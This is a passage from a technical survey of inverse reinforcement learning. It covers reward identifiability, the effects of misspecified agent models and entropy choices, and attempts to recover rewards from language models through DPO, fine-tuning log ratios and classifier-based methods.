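In many environments, action probabilities are far above their lower limit. The child who gains 1 per minute from the view presses red 29% of the time, while the corresponding lower limit for two actions is 10^−12. In other environments, a softmax agent's probability of choosing the worse action does become exponentially small. Suppose one button leads to a reward of 1 per step forever and the other to −1. The gap in Q-values is 18, so a softmax agent with λ = 1 presses the worse button about once in 66 million choices, and an agent with q = 1/2 presses it about once in 361.

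The comparison also reverses if the Shannon and Tsallis agents behave alike. When the rarest action has probability p, the bound on how sharply the regulariser's gradient changes grows as 1/p for Shannon entropy and as 1/p^1.5 for q = 1/2. This fits the earlier finding that sampling errors in rare actions matter more under q = 1/2. The Tsallis advantage in the corollary arises entirely because Tsallis agents take poor actions more often than Shannon agents with the same λ and R.

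### Learning from several agents

The 2024 paper also gives an algorithm that finds a reward fitting all the agents at once by minimising the sum of their losses. Each round works like a step of feature matching with a separate weight for every state-action pair, except that the algorithm sums the differences in visit frequencies over all the environments before changing the reward. The policies need only be nearly optimal, and the algorithm estimates their visit frequencies from recorded behaviour. If the new reward falls outside the allowed class, the algorithm replaces it with the nearest reward in the class. At the end, it returns the average of all the rewards tried.

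Theorem 4.1 guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ, each of K agents has a loss of at most ε̂ under the returned reward. (This δ is a chance of failure, not a difference in values.) The absolute rewards must sum to at most 1, and losses are in the paper's units. For each agent, the theorem requires

128K log(6|S|n/δ)/ε̂² demonstrations,

and the algorithm must run for 256K²/ε̂² rounds. With two agents, 36 states, four actions, δ = 0.05 and ε̂ = 0.1, this is about 250,000 demonstrations per agent and 102,400 rounds. When γ = 0.9, each demonstration needs 55 steps.

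Combining this with Corollary 3.13 gives an end-to-end guarantee, but an impractical one. With λ = 1 and the most favourable conceivable values of θ₂ and ν, the two theorems would still require more than 10^52 demonstrations per agent under Shannon entropy, and more than 10^35 under Tsallis entropy, to guarantee ε = 0.1 in every new environment.

The paper's experiment needed far fewer demonstrations to show an improvement. It used a grid of 36 cells in which an agent could move up, down, left or right, and with probability β the wind pushed it one step further. There were two demonstrators, one in a north wind and the other in an east wind of the same strength. Both were soft-optimal with λ = 0.3 for the same reward, which gave 1 or −1 to each of ten randomly chosen state-action pairs. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour used ten such random rewards and varied β from 0.01 to 1 and the number of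 demonstrations from 1,000 to a million.

They then used the recovered reward in two new environments, one with a full-strength south wind and one with no wind and the effects of the four actions rotated. A stronger wind increased the second principal angle between the demonstrators' environments. As this angle grew, the recovered reward came closer to the true one, and using it led to smaller losses in both new environments, especially the one with rotated actions. When the angle was small, the result depended heavily on the randomly chosen starting reward.

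The method needed many demonstrations, partly because it estimated a separate reward for each of 144 state-action pairs. Estimating rewards from a few features instead would require fewer demonstrations. The experiment tested only Shannon entropy, so it gives no evidence about whether Tsallis agents are easier to learn from.

### Choosing where to watch the agent

When demonstrations are hard to collect but environments are easy to alter, an observer can choose the environment for the next demonstration. For example, a robotics laboratory can easily change an object's friction or weight, but needs a skilled operator for each demonstration. Buening and colleagues designed environments adaptively for this purpose, but without a guarantee on the number of demonstrations needed. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026)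 gives such a guarantee for an observer who picks from a fixed list of environments.

Their method measures the information in an environment by how much the agent's behaviour there would change if the reward's weights changed slightly. The amount differs by direction in the space of weights. For example, a lift whose buttons do nothing gives no information about the value of its floors.

The method first cycles through the list of environments until its reward estimate is good enough to identify the informative ones. It then always requests a demonstration in the environment that offers the most information about directions where it has gathered little. Villin and colleagues prove that the loss in each listed environment is at most this information gain times a factor that is the same for all of them, so the current reward has the weakest guarantee in the environment with the largest gain.

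Suppose the list has ten lifts and the buttons work in only one. An observer who keeps cycling through the list learns nothing from nine out of ten demonstrations, while an observer using the active phase would choose the working lift every time.

The guaranteed loss in the listed environments falls roughly as 1/n after n rounds, at a rate that doesn't depend on the length of the list. The loss bound in the 2024 guarantee falls more slowly, as 1/√n for n demonstrations. The new result assumes a reward that is a weighted sum of known features, a known temperature and a fixed number of steps. The method's first phase can also be long in theory, because the information it requires grows with the fourth power of the number of steps, but a much shorter first phase worked in the experiments. Villin and colleagues report that their method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives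 to recover an equally transferable reward. For environments outside the list, the guarantee includes an error that more demonstrations can't remove.

### One environment and no further information

Sometimes the observer has demonstrations from only one environment but must still act in another. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, sort the existing approaches into three groups. "Best-case" methods use any reward that fits the demonstrations, in the hope that it is the true one. "Worst-case" methods minimise the policy's greatest possible loss, and "on-average" methods minimise its average loss over the rewards that fit.

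Lazzati and Metelli favour averaging, and they measure loss by reward, without entropy bonuses. The return of a fixed policy is then linear in the reward, so its average return over many rewards equals its return under the average reward. The observer therefore only has to compute the centroid of the set of consistent rewards and plan with it.

The set of consistent rewards is unbounded, so the observer must restrict it to a bounded set before taking an average. Lazzati and Metelli show that allowing only rewards between −1 and 1 and weighting them equally makes some policies more likely than others before the observer has seen any behaviour. They construct bounded sets without this bias, derive formulas for their centroids, and estimate the centroids from demonstrations.

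Averaging the rewards that explain an agent gives a defensible guess, but it can't supply missing information. In the lift with the better view, the rewards between −1 and 1 that explain the agent have an average δ of 0.70 when weighted equally. After the electrician swaps the buttons, B is the better choice only if δ is above 0.77. An agent that plans with the average reward would therefore always head for A, although the agent it is meant to copy prefers B.

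## What happens when the assumed model of the agent is wrong?

Even with a second environment, an observer can identify the reward only if they have the right model of the agent, including its temperature λ, discount factor γ, transition probabilities and entropy. An observer who gets one of these wrong can usually still find a reward that fits a single policy perfectly. As *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* notes, the method returns a well-defined answer even when the agent isn't soft-optimal, but that answer need not be the agent's reward.

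### Temperature

Only the ratio of reward to λ affects behaviour, so for any positive number c, the pairs (r, λ) and (cr, cλ) produce the same policy in every environment. In the lift with the better view, an observer might know that only the floor matters but assume λ = 2 instead of 1. This observer would conclude that floor B is worth 3.08 per step instead of 1.54, but would still rank all policies correctly. The observer would also predict the agent's behaviour in a new lift correctly, as long as the prediction also used λ = 2.

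A wrong temperature does more harm when the observer combines it with a fact about the size of the reward. Suppose the observer knows that staying earns 0 in A and 1.54 in B, but again assumes λ = 2. The known-action method then gives v(A) = 32.2 and v(B) = 19.9. It infers a reward of 13.9 for going from A to B and −12.3 for going back, while the true rewards are 0 and 1.54. The inferred reward explains the agent's behaviour in the old lift, but after an electrician swaps the buttons, it predicts that the agent will almost always head for A.

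The agent must also have the same λ everywhere. If a child is twice as careful on one floor as on the other, an observer who assumes a single λ will infer that the same preference is twice as strong on the floor where the child is more careful.

### Discount factor

Let γ be the agent's discount factor, V its value function and γ̂ the discount factor that the observer assumes. The agent's policy satisfies λ log π(a|s) = r(s,a) + γE[V(s')] − V(s). If the observer happens to choose v = V, the inversion formula returns

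r̂(s,a) = r(s,a) + (γ − γ̂)E[V(s')].

Any other choice of v only adds potential shaping with discount factor γ̂. An observer who underestimates the agent's patience therefore attributes to the agent an extra preference for actions that lead to good states.

Assuming a state-only reward doesn't remove the error. The equations for v then give V multiplied by γ/γ̂, and up to a constant the reward becomes

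r̂(s) = r(s) + (γ/γ̂ − 1)V(s).

With γ = 0.9 and γ̂ = 0.5, the observer concludes that floor B is worth 2.77 per step. In a long corridor with a prize at the end, V rises towards the prize, so the observer would infer nonexistent rewards along the way. The state-only reward still fits the data perfectly, so the observer can't detect the error from the data.

A person who plans only a few steps ahead causes a similar error. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, give the example of a grid with one reward at the top and another at the bottom. A person who looks at most four steps ahead sees only the bottom reward and goes there. An observer who assumes the person is Boltzmann-rational infers that the bottom reward isn't much smaller than the top one, because a Boltzmann-rational person would take this path only in that case.

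Chan and colleagues also compared reward inference using the correct model of a person's bias with inference using a Boltzmann-rational model, in random MDPs and a driving environment. When the observer knew the bias, the bias sometimes hindered inference and sometimes helped. Using the wrong model impaired inference much more than the biases themselves did. Skalse and Abate add that people seem to discount hyperbolically, which no single value of γ can reproduce.

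### Transitions, beliefs and options

If the observer has the wrong transition probabilities, the same substitution gives

r̂(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ(E[V(s')] − Ê[V(s')]),

where Ê is the average under the observer's probabilities. Suppose the observer believes that each button in the lift does the opposite of what it should 10% of the time. Heading for B then seems less effective than it is, so the observer thinks the agent must want B more, and estimates its extra reward at 1.93 per step.

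The formula also applies if the observer is right about the environment and the agent is wrong. In that case, E is the average under the agent's beliefs. A child who prefers B but doesn't know that the electrician has swapped the buttons will head for A 80% of the time. An observer who knows about the swap and assumes that the child does too will conclude that A is worth 1.54 more than B.

The model can also be wrong about which options the agent had. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) describes a shopper who can't properly evaluate a cheaper package and buys one with flashy packaging. A robot that assumes the shopper compared both will infer that the shopper likes the packaging. In the most extreme case, the robot assumes the person chose the best available option when they chose the worst, and it learns nearly the opposite of the true reward.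 Some errors about the options do much less harm than others, so Freedman and colleagues suggest that a designer who is unsure should deliberately err in the safer direction.

### The wrong entropy

An agent with Tsallis entropy, q = 1/2 and λ = 1, has Q-values of 1, 0.5 and −1 for the three actions in some state. It takes these actions with probabilities of about 0.60, 0.31 and 0.09. An observer who assumes Shannon entropy calculates the gaps between the Q-values from the logarithms of these probabilities.

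| Gap below the best action | True | Inferred with Shannon entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Middle action | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| Worst action | 2.00 | 1.87 |

Here one gap grows and the other shrinks, so neither potential shaping nor a wrong temperature can explain the error. Potential shaping leaves the gaps unchanged, and a wrong temperature would multiply both by the same number.

The observer still orders the actions correctly and can always identify the best one in a state, because under both entropies an action with a higher Q-value has a higher probability. But the observer can misrank policies that mix actions. If all three actions lead to the same place, always taking the middle action loses 0.5 per step compared with always taking the best. Taking the best action 70% of the time and the worst 30% of the time loses 0.6. The observer estimates these losses at 0.65 and 0.56, so it prefers the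 second policy, which is worse.

Comparisons between states can also be wrong. Suppose a child visits two rooms and has the same entropy and temperature in both. In each room, one button gives a sweet, the others give nothing, and every button leads to the same next state.

| | Room with 2 buttons | Room with 10 buttons |
|---|---|---|
| True reward from the sweet | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| Presses of the sweet button | 78% | 26% |
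| Presses of each other button | 22% | 8% |
| Reward inferred with Shannon entropy | 1.27 | 1.13 |

The child prefers the sweet in the second room, but the observer concludes the opposite. With q = 1/2, extra buttons make the choice between any two buttons more even. The observer assumes a softmax agent, whose odds between two buttons don't depend on the others, and so mistakes the effect of the extra buttons for a weaker preference.

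### Can behaviour reveal the entropy?

q can't be inferred from a single policy that uses every action, because Lemma 1 of Jeon and colleagues shows that for each value of q, or any other steep regulariser, there is a reward that explains the policy. More data from the same environment won't help. Only an action with probability zero would rule out q ≤ 1, and no finite sample can confirm that an action's probability is zero.

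A second environment can help the observer detect a wrong entropy. The observer needs only some of the equations to find the values and can use the rest to check the assumed entropy. With 10 states and 5 actions, at least 31 equations are left over, and a wrong entropy is unlikely to satisfy them all.

But a wrong model can also fit the observed behaviour exactly. In the lift with the better view, an agent with q = 1/2 heads for B 84% of the time when γ = 0.9 and 73% when γ = 0.5, from either floor. An observer who assumes Shannon entropy can find a reward that fits both policies exactly. Under this reward, B is worth 1.56 more per step, and the agent also gets 0.23 for pressing whichever button leads to B. The button reward is an artefact of assuming the wrong entropy. A third discount factor would reveal the error. At γ = 0 the agent actually presses each button half the time, while the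 inferred reward predicts 56% for the button that leads to B. The observer would need about 300 choices for this difference to reach two standard errors.

Restricting the reward can help too. A state-only reward may fit under one entropy but not another, as in the earlier example of the lift that moves one floor at a time. An experimenter could also pay the agent known amounts, for example to press one of two buttons that it otherwise values equally. The table compares an agent with q = 1/2 and λ = 1 to a softmax agent whose temperature, 0.79, makes the two match at the lowest payment.

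| Payment | Presses of the paid button, q = 1/2 | Presses of the paid button, Shannon |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78% | 78% |
| 2 | 89% | 93% |
| 4 | 96% | 99.4% |
| 8 | 98.8% | 99.996% |

The payments also fix the scale of the reward, and therefore λ. But the test works only if a payment of 8 is worth eight times as much to the agent as a payment of 1. A softmax agent who values each extra coin less than the last could produce exactly the middle column, so the observer can learn which entropy the agent uses only by assuming something about the reward.

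### Which errors does a model tolerate?

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give a general definition of robustness. Let f be the model that the observer assumes and g the process that really turns the agent's reward into a policy. Before applying the definition, we choose which rewards to count as equivalent. The model f is then robust to g if four conditions hold:

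1. Whenever f(r₁) = g(r₂), the rewards r₁ and r₂ are equivalent. An observer who sees the policy g(r₂) and infers r₁ has therefore made no important mistake.
2. Rewards that give the same policy under f are equivalent, so the method works when the model is right.
3. Every policy that g can produce is also possible under f.
4. f and g are different.

Skalse and Abate use two kinds of equivalence between rewards. The weaker requires the two rewards to have the same optimal policies, and the stronger requires them to rank all policies in the same order. Optimality and ranking refer to reward alone, without entropy bonuses.

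| Assumed model | Errors that preserve the optimal policies | Errors that preserve the ranking of all policies |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary optimal agent | None | None |
| Boltzmann-rational agent | Any, if the agent uses every action and takes the truly best ones most often | Only a wrong temperature |
| Soft-optimal agent | Some, but they have no simple description | Only a wrong temperature |

They don't study Tsallis entropy separately, but the last column covers every alternative model, so it also rules out robustness to a Tsallis agent.

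Under the weaker standard, the Boltzmann-rational model is robust to many errors about the agent, but not always when the agent is soft-optimal. Suppose a child chooses between two rooms and then presses one of ten buttons inside. In the first room, one button gives a reward of 1 and the others give −100. In the second, all ten give 0. With γ = 0.9 and λ = 1, a soft-optimal child chooses the second room 76% of the time because it allows more entropy. An observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality wrongly concludes that the second room offers more reward.

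The opposite mistake does less harm in the first lift. Suppose a Boltzmann-rational child loses 0.9 by pressing red on the ground floor and 5 by pressing red upstairs. An observer who knows that green earns nothing, but wrongly assumes the child is soft-optimal, infers losses of 1.20 and 5.30. Always pressing green is still optimal under the inferred losses, but the ratio between them is wrong.

In later work, Skalse and Abate explain why the temperature is an exception. Suppose that multiplying the reward by a positive number never changes a model's policy. We could then shrink any reward towards zero without changing the policy. If the model is continuous, that policy must be the one for a reward of zero, so every reward leads to the same policy. In a useful continuous model, the policy must therefore depend on the reward's scale. Scale doesn't affect how a reward ranks policies, so an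 observer can get it wrong without harm.

### Can a small error in the model cause a large error in the reward?

In 2023, Skalse and Abate showed that a wrong discount factor or wrong transition probabilities can change the optimal policies, but they expected nearly correct values to give nearly correct answers. Their 2024 paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, proves that this is not guaranteed.

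They measure the distance between two rewards in three steps. First, they remove from each reward whatever potential shaping (and any redistribution of reward between possible next states) can account for. Then they scale what is left to length one. The distance is half the length of the difference between the results. It is 0 if the rewards rank all policies in the same order and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. A distance of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60° between the standardised rewards. (Skalse and Abate describe this as nearly orthogonal, but orthogonal rewards are 0.71 apart.)

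By this measure, using Shannon entropy for the three-action agent with q = 1/2 gives an error of only 0.05. But for an error in the discount factor, the guaranteed bound is at least 0.5, however close γ̂ is to γ, unless the agent's actions don't affect the next state. The same holds for any error in the transition probabilities when rewards can depend on the next state.

The proof for the discount factor uses large amounts of shaping. Suppose a person can walk straight home or go through a café. Shaping adds 900 to the reward for entering the café and subtracts 1,000 from the reward for leaving it one step later. These changes cancel at a discount factor of 0.9, but at 0.89 they add 10 to the value of the café route. An observer who assumes 0.9 can't tell the old reward from the new one, although the two may lead to opposite choices at 0.89.

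Skalse and Abate illustrate wrong transition probabilities with a grid where a step to the right goes right, up-right or down-right with equal probability. Two rewards that depend on the exact direction of movement can have the same average under these moves. But if the observer wrongly assumes that every step goes where the agent aims, one reward favours going right and the other left.

Both proofs use the worst case among all possible rewards. If every reward in the café example must be between −1 and 1, the same trick changes the comparison by at most 0.02, which is harmless when the person's real preferences are much larger. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the rewards could avoid some of their negative results, but only if the true reward satisfies the restriction.

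The 2024 paper also proves that, under any continuous model, an arbitrarily small error in the policy can lead to a distance of 1 or more. Such an error can come from a slightly wrong model or a finite sample. For example, a child who gains 0.01 per minute from the view presses green 50.2% of the time, and one who loses 0.01 presses it 49.8% of the time. These rewards are opposites, but an error of half a percentage point is enough to mistake one for the other.

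Fixing the size of the rewards doesn't solve the problem, because shaping could make up most of that size and leave only a tiny real preference. The observer could instead set a minimum and maximum size for what remains after removing shaping. Under the soft-optimal model in a finite MDP, different standardised rewards then always lead to clearly different policies, so a small enough error in the policy guarantees a small error in the reward. How small the policy error must be depends on the environment, and the earlier bounds on transfer suggest that it may have to be very small.

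Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, also construct small biases that cause arbitrarily large errors in the reward. But they prove a more hopeful result under further assumptions: the reward error is at most proportional to the model error, so improving the model of the person would reliably improve the inferred reward. They check their theory in control tasks with simulated and human data.

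Skalse and Abate object that these results assume a single best-fitting reward, which potential shaping usually rules out. They add that the results also assume a technical condition that Hong and colleagues don't show to be typical. They also object to measuring error by the ordinary distance between rewards, because two tiny rewards can be close together and still rank policies in opposite orders. The disagreement is mainly about which rewards and biases to allow. Worst-case theorems don't establish how common large errors are, and guarantees under favourable assumptions rely on conditions that real people may not satisfy.

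### Learning the model and the reward together

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that an observer needs further assumptions to learn both the reward and the model of the agent from the same behaviour. They describe a person by a reward and a planner, a function that turns any reward into a policy. The planner contains all the person's skill, biases and mistakes. The observer knows the person's policy π in every situation and has to split it into a planner and a reward.

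Any reward is compatible with the observed policy π, because some planner ignores the reward it is given and always returns π. A robot meant to help the person therefore can't rule out any reward. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem to show that, whatever the robot does, its loss under some reward is at least half the largest possible loss.

The natural response is to prefer simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. For a deterministic policy, they compare a reasonable explanation with four others:

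| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Follows π whatever the reward is | 0 for everything |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for the action that π takes, 0 for the others |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for the action that π takes, 0 for the others |
| The reasonable planner, but pursuing the opposite of its reward | The reasonable reward with its sign reversed |

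The second row resembles the reward λ log π, which explains a softmax policy without assuming that the agent cares about the future. For a soft-optimal agent, the last row changes (r, λ) to (−r, −λ). This is the scaling from the start of this section with c = −1, so only the assumption that λ is positive rules it out.

The argument about simplicity has three steps:

1. Applying a planner to its reward gives the policy and takes only a few lines of code. No explanation can therefore be much simpler than the policy itself.
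2. A few lines of code can turn the policy into any of the first three explanations. They are therefore at most slightly more complex than the policy, and so close to the simplest possible.
3. Reversing two signs also takes very little code, so the last explanation is about as simple as the reasonable one.

These steps don't show that the reasonable explanation is more complex than the first three. The shortest program for π might contain the person's real planner and reward, in which case all the explanations would be about equally simple. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, with informal arguments but no proof, that the reasonable explanation is more complex, because it must specify how strong each bias is, and people's judgements about what is rational vary between cultures and even with the order of questions. But even if the explanations are equally simple, simplicity alone can't select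 the right reward.

One objection is that program length depends on the programming language, so the right explanation could be a single symbol in a language designed for the purpose. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and limit their claim to languages in which the basic operations, such as reversing a sign, are short. They also consider counting a program's running time, but the simplest degenerate explanation runs about as fast as the policy. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude the first three explanations. They call this rule ad hoc and expect other degenerate explanations to satisfy it by dividing the complexity differently.

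People constantly judge what others want and when they are being irrational, and they often reach the same judgements. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions about which rewards are plausible and what counts as roughly rational, so they don't conclude that inferring preferences is hopeless. They call these assumptions normative because they can't be learned from behaviour alone. In maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, the normative assumption is that the agent is soft-optimal with a positive λ, and every identification result depends on it.

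Evidence about how the agent makes decisions may also help. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann's appendix, Alice calls Bob's bet in a poker game. She may want to win his money, or she may be attracted to him and want to flatter him by losing. These two rewards are exact opposites in this hand. She calls either because she wants money and her cards suggest that she will win, or because she wants to lose and Bob's confident manner suggests that he has the better hand. An observer who could see whether her decision used the cards or Bob's manner could tell the two motives apart. But the observer would first have to know which parts of her brain represent the cards and which represent Bob, and that also requires assumptions.

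## What does the method recover from a language model?

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it gives every token in its vocabulary a score called a logit, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities. A soft-optimal agent chooses actions using a softmax of its Q-values, so several papers treat the logits as Q-values and calculate a reward from them.

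Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) conclude in *From r to Q* that every language model is soft-optimal for some reward. This is correct but gives little information about any particular model, because even a network with random weights ends in a softmax and is therefore soft-optimal for some reward.

### Text as a Markov decision process

In the token MDP, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token, and the transition appends that token. Transitions are therefore deterministic, and a special token ends the response. Most papers use no discounting (γ = 1). The earlier uniqueness proof needed γ below 1, but the fixed-horizon version applies here because responses have a maximum length.

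The inversion formula becomes

r(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − v(s'),

where v is zero once the response is finished. Adding this up over a response y to a prompt x cancels every value except the first:

total reward of y = λ log π(y|x) + v(x).

π(y|x) is the probability of the whole response, the product of its token probabilities. If λ is known, the model's behaviour determines the total reward of each finished response up to one constant per prompt. It doesn't determine how that total is divided among the tokens, because v can take any value after each unfinished text.

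Suppose a model answers a prompt in two words. It starts with "very" half the time, and then continues with "good" 80% of the time and "bad" 20% of the time. With λ = 1 and v(x) = 0, all of these rewards explain its behaviour:

| Value after "very" | Reward for "very" | Reward for "good" | Reward for "bad" | Total for "very good" | Total for "very bad" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.69 | −0.22 | −1.61 | −0.92 | −2.30 |
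| −0.69 | 0 | −0.92 | −2.30 | −0.92 | −2.30 |
| 5 | −5.69 | 4.78 | 3.39 | −0.92 | −2.30 |

In the second row, the whole reward arrives with the last token. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) and *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) both describe this kind of training. An observer who knows that earlier tokens earned nothing can work out how the reward is divided among tokens, but must learn this from the training procedure, because the model's behaviour doesn't show it. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) gives each response a single reward, so it doesn't need to divide the reward among tokens.

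Some of the extra information that helps identify the reward in other environments doesn't help with a language model. Assuming that the reward depends only on the state still doesn't determine it, because we can raise the reward for the text "very" by 5 and lower the reward for every text that extends it by one token by 5 without changing the policy. A new prompt doesn't provide a second environment either, because it is another starting state in the same MDP, with its own unknown values.

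### The reference model and direct preference optimisation

Developers often fine-tune an existing model, the reference π_ref, to maximise a reward minus λ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from π_ref. This is the relative-entropy penalty discussed earlier, and subtracting the extra reward of λ log π_ref that it implies gives

total reward of y = λ log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + v(x).

With λ = 0.1, if fine-tuning doubles the probability of one response and halves that of another, the first response's reward is higher than the second's by 0.1 × log 4 ≈ 0.14.

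Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses this identity to train a model from people's comparisons of two responses. The usual method first fits a separate reward model to the comparisons, assuming that the odds of preferring y₁ to y₂ are exp(R(y₁) − R(y₂)), where R is the total reward. It then trains the language model by reinforcement learning. Because both responses answer the same prompt, v(x) cancels from R(y₁) − R(y₂), leaving only the log ratios of the two models' probabilities, so DPO can adjust the language model directly until its log ratios fit the comparisons. DPO doesn't infer an existing model's reward, because its evidence about the reward comes from people's judgements.

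Rafailov and colleagues derive the same result in the token MDP, where each log ratio is a sum over tokens. One of their formulas gives the prompt constant as −Z(x), a misprint for +λ log Z(x), where Z(x) is the normalising constant. To examine the individual terms, they altered a summary of a post about a job offer, changing the salary from 38,000 to 250,000 and the position from entry-level to management. A model trained with DPO on whole summaries gave low log ratios to the wrong tokens, while those of the other tokens stayed similar.

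A token's log ratio, multiplied by λ, is its advantage, r(s,a) + v(s') − v(s). If the reward arrives only at the end, this is the change in value that the token causes, so the wrong salary can have a low log ratio even though its own reward is zero. The policy and the reference determine the advantage, but Rafailov and colleagues support their claim about it with a few examples and no numerical test.

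They also searched for responses with a high total log probability. Keeping the five highest-scoring partial summaries at each step raised the model's win rate against human-preferred summaries by 10 to 15 percentage points, with GPT-4 as the judge. Keeping more than five produced very long summaries and lowered the win rate, so a higher total log probability didn't reliably mean a better summary.

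### Does supervised fine-tuning learn a reward?

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to predict the tokens of example responses. Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Imitation* that it also learns a reward for each token. They use the telescoping sum again to prove that the fine-tuning objective equals that of IQ-Learn, the method that searches over Q-functions, when γ = 1 and there is no penalty on the reward.

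This fits the earlier result that inverse reinforcement learning with an unrestricted reward adds nothing to behaviour cloning, which is what supervised fine-tuning is.

Li and colleagues also claim that the error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the policy. Their theorem requires a strongly convex penalty on the reward, but the equivalence with fine-tuning holds only without such a penalty. The theorem also assumes that the learner matches the demonstrator exactly at the solution. Under these conditions, the "true" reward in the theorem is the one with the smallest penalty. If the penalty is the sum of squares, that reward is zero everywhere, whatever the demonstrator did.

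Their practical method doesn't depend on this theorem. It gives each token the reward

log π(a|s) − log π_half(a|s),

where π is the fine-tuned model and π_half is a copy saved halfway through fine-tuning. Using log π alone would penalise long responses, because every extra token adds a number that is zero or negative. Subtracting log π_half reduces this bias, but it isn't potential shaping and so changes which responses are best. The new reward favours responses that became more likely during the second half of fine-tuning.

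Li and colleagues fine-tuned four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters on 100,000 examples, then trained them further on the same prompts with this reward. They used GPT-4o to compare the resulting models with the original fine-tuned models on three sets of instructions.

| Training reward | Win rate against the fine-tuned model |
|---|---|
| Log ratio, paid token by token | 55–67% |
| Log ratio, paid at the end of the response | 47–66% |
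| log π alone, paid token by token | 40–51% |

Rewarding the model token by token gave a higher win rate than rewarding it only at the end in all 12 comparisons, although the gap was less than six points except on Mistral-7B. The total reward is the same either way, so the optimal policy is too. Dividing the reward differently can still make learning easier, which was the original purpose of potential shaping.

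These results support using the log ratio as a training signal. They don't show that it is the reward behind the examples, because there was no known reward to compare it with. Many of the example responses came from other language models, so the "expert" behind them was not a person with preferences.

### A claim of uniqueness

Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) claim in *LC-ERD* that the reward recovered from a language model is unique. They accept that potential shaping can change the reward without changing the policy, but argue that the softmax removes this freedom because the probabilities must sum to one.

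That constraint doesn't determine the values. Adding 5 to every logit after the text "very" raises the value there by 5 and leaves the probabilities unchanged. If we read the logits as Q-values, this changes the rewards from the first row of the earlier table to the third. The method can therefore recover different rewards from two networks that generate text with the same probabilities.

Earlier in its appendix, the paper selects one reward by assuming that the raw logits equal the Q-values exactly. The training loss depends only on the probabilities, so it is the same for any two sets of logits that give the same probabilities. Which set the network learns depends on its architecture, starting weights and training method.

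The paper also describes the reward as having the smallest possible norm but does not derive this. If we trained a separate logit for every token in every state, starting from zero, gradient descent would keep each state's average logit at zero. This would give the smallest logits that fit the probabilities, but not necessarily the smallest rewards. A real network shares weights between states, so even the result about logits need not hold.

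The training method in *LC-ERD* doesn't depend on the claim that the reward is unique, because it adds a shaping term that cancels the disputed values. This leaves λ log π and a term that compares the current model with a consensus of successful solutions. The method raised the success rate of Qwen2.5-72B on a set of mathematics problems from 46.2% to 65.2%. But it also trains on sampled solutions whose final answers pass a check, so the improvement isn't evidence that the reward is unique.

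### Recovering a known training signal

A better test is to fine-tune a model on a known reward, infer a reward from the model's responses, and compare the two.

Suppose a classifier is given two responses to the same prompt, one from the fine-tuned model and one from the reference, and must identify which is which. The odds that the first came from the fine-tuned model equal π/π_ref for the first response divided by π/π_ref for the second. If the classifier scores each response and uses the difference in scores as the log-odds, the optimal score for each response is log(π/π_ref) plus a constant for the prompt. If fine-tuning reached its optimum, this score equals the total reward divided by λ, again up to a constant.

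In *Learning from Failures*, Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025) used pairs like these. They fine-tuned models with 135 to 410 million parameters to write less toxic text, using a public toxicity classifier as the reward. For each model family, they collected 20,000 pairs of responses and trained a small network to score the fine-tuned model's response higher.

Their method puts extra weight on "failures", which are pairs that the network ranks wrongly or scores almost equally. It finds them either from the gap between the scores or from labels that mark which responses are toxic. In the results for Pythia-410M below, AUC measures how well the reward separates toxic from non-toxic responses, and the last column is zero if the recovered and true rewards differ only by a scale factor and an added constant.

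| Method | AUC | Distance from the true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Standard maximum margin | 0.894 | 0.686 |
| Standard maximum entropy | 0.885 | 0.709 |
| Maximum entropy, failures found from labels | 0.909 | 0.628 |
| Maximum entropy, failures found from score gaps | 0.922 | 0.822 |

The best classifier is the furthest of the four from the true reward, although according to the paper's text, finding failures without labels gives the smallest distance. Labels gave the closest method extra information about toxicity.

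Patel and colleagues prove that stricter requirements on the failures leave fewer possible rewards, though those that remain are not necessarily closer to the true reward. Both responses in a pair are random samples, so the fine-tuned model's response is sometimes the more toxic one. Requiring the reward to favor that response excludes the true reward, and giving failures extra weight can make this problem worse.

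The recovered rewards were also useful for the task they came from. Fine-tuning a base model again with them reduced the rate of toxic responses to about 6% with the failure-aware reward and 9% with the standard one, compared with 4% for the true reward.

In *IR3*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) applied the classifier idea to Llama-2-7B after fine-tuning it on five known reward models. Each comparison contained one response from the fine-tuned model and several from the original. The rank correlation between the recovered and true rewards was between 0.81 and 0.89, and the two rewards agreed on 84% to 88% of pairwise comparisons. The paper's introduction gives the correlation as at least 0.89 in every case, but the results contradict this. Increasing the data from 5,000 to 50,000 pairs raised the correlation from 0.79 to 0.89.

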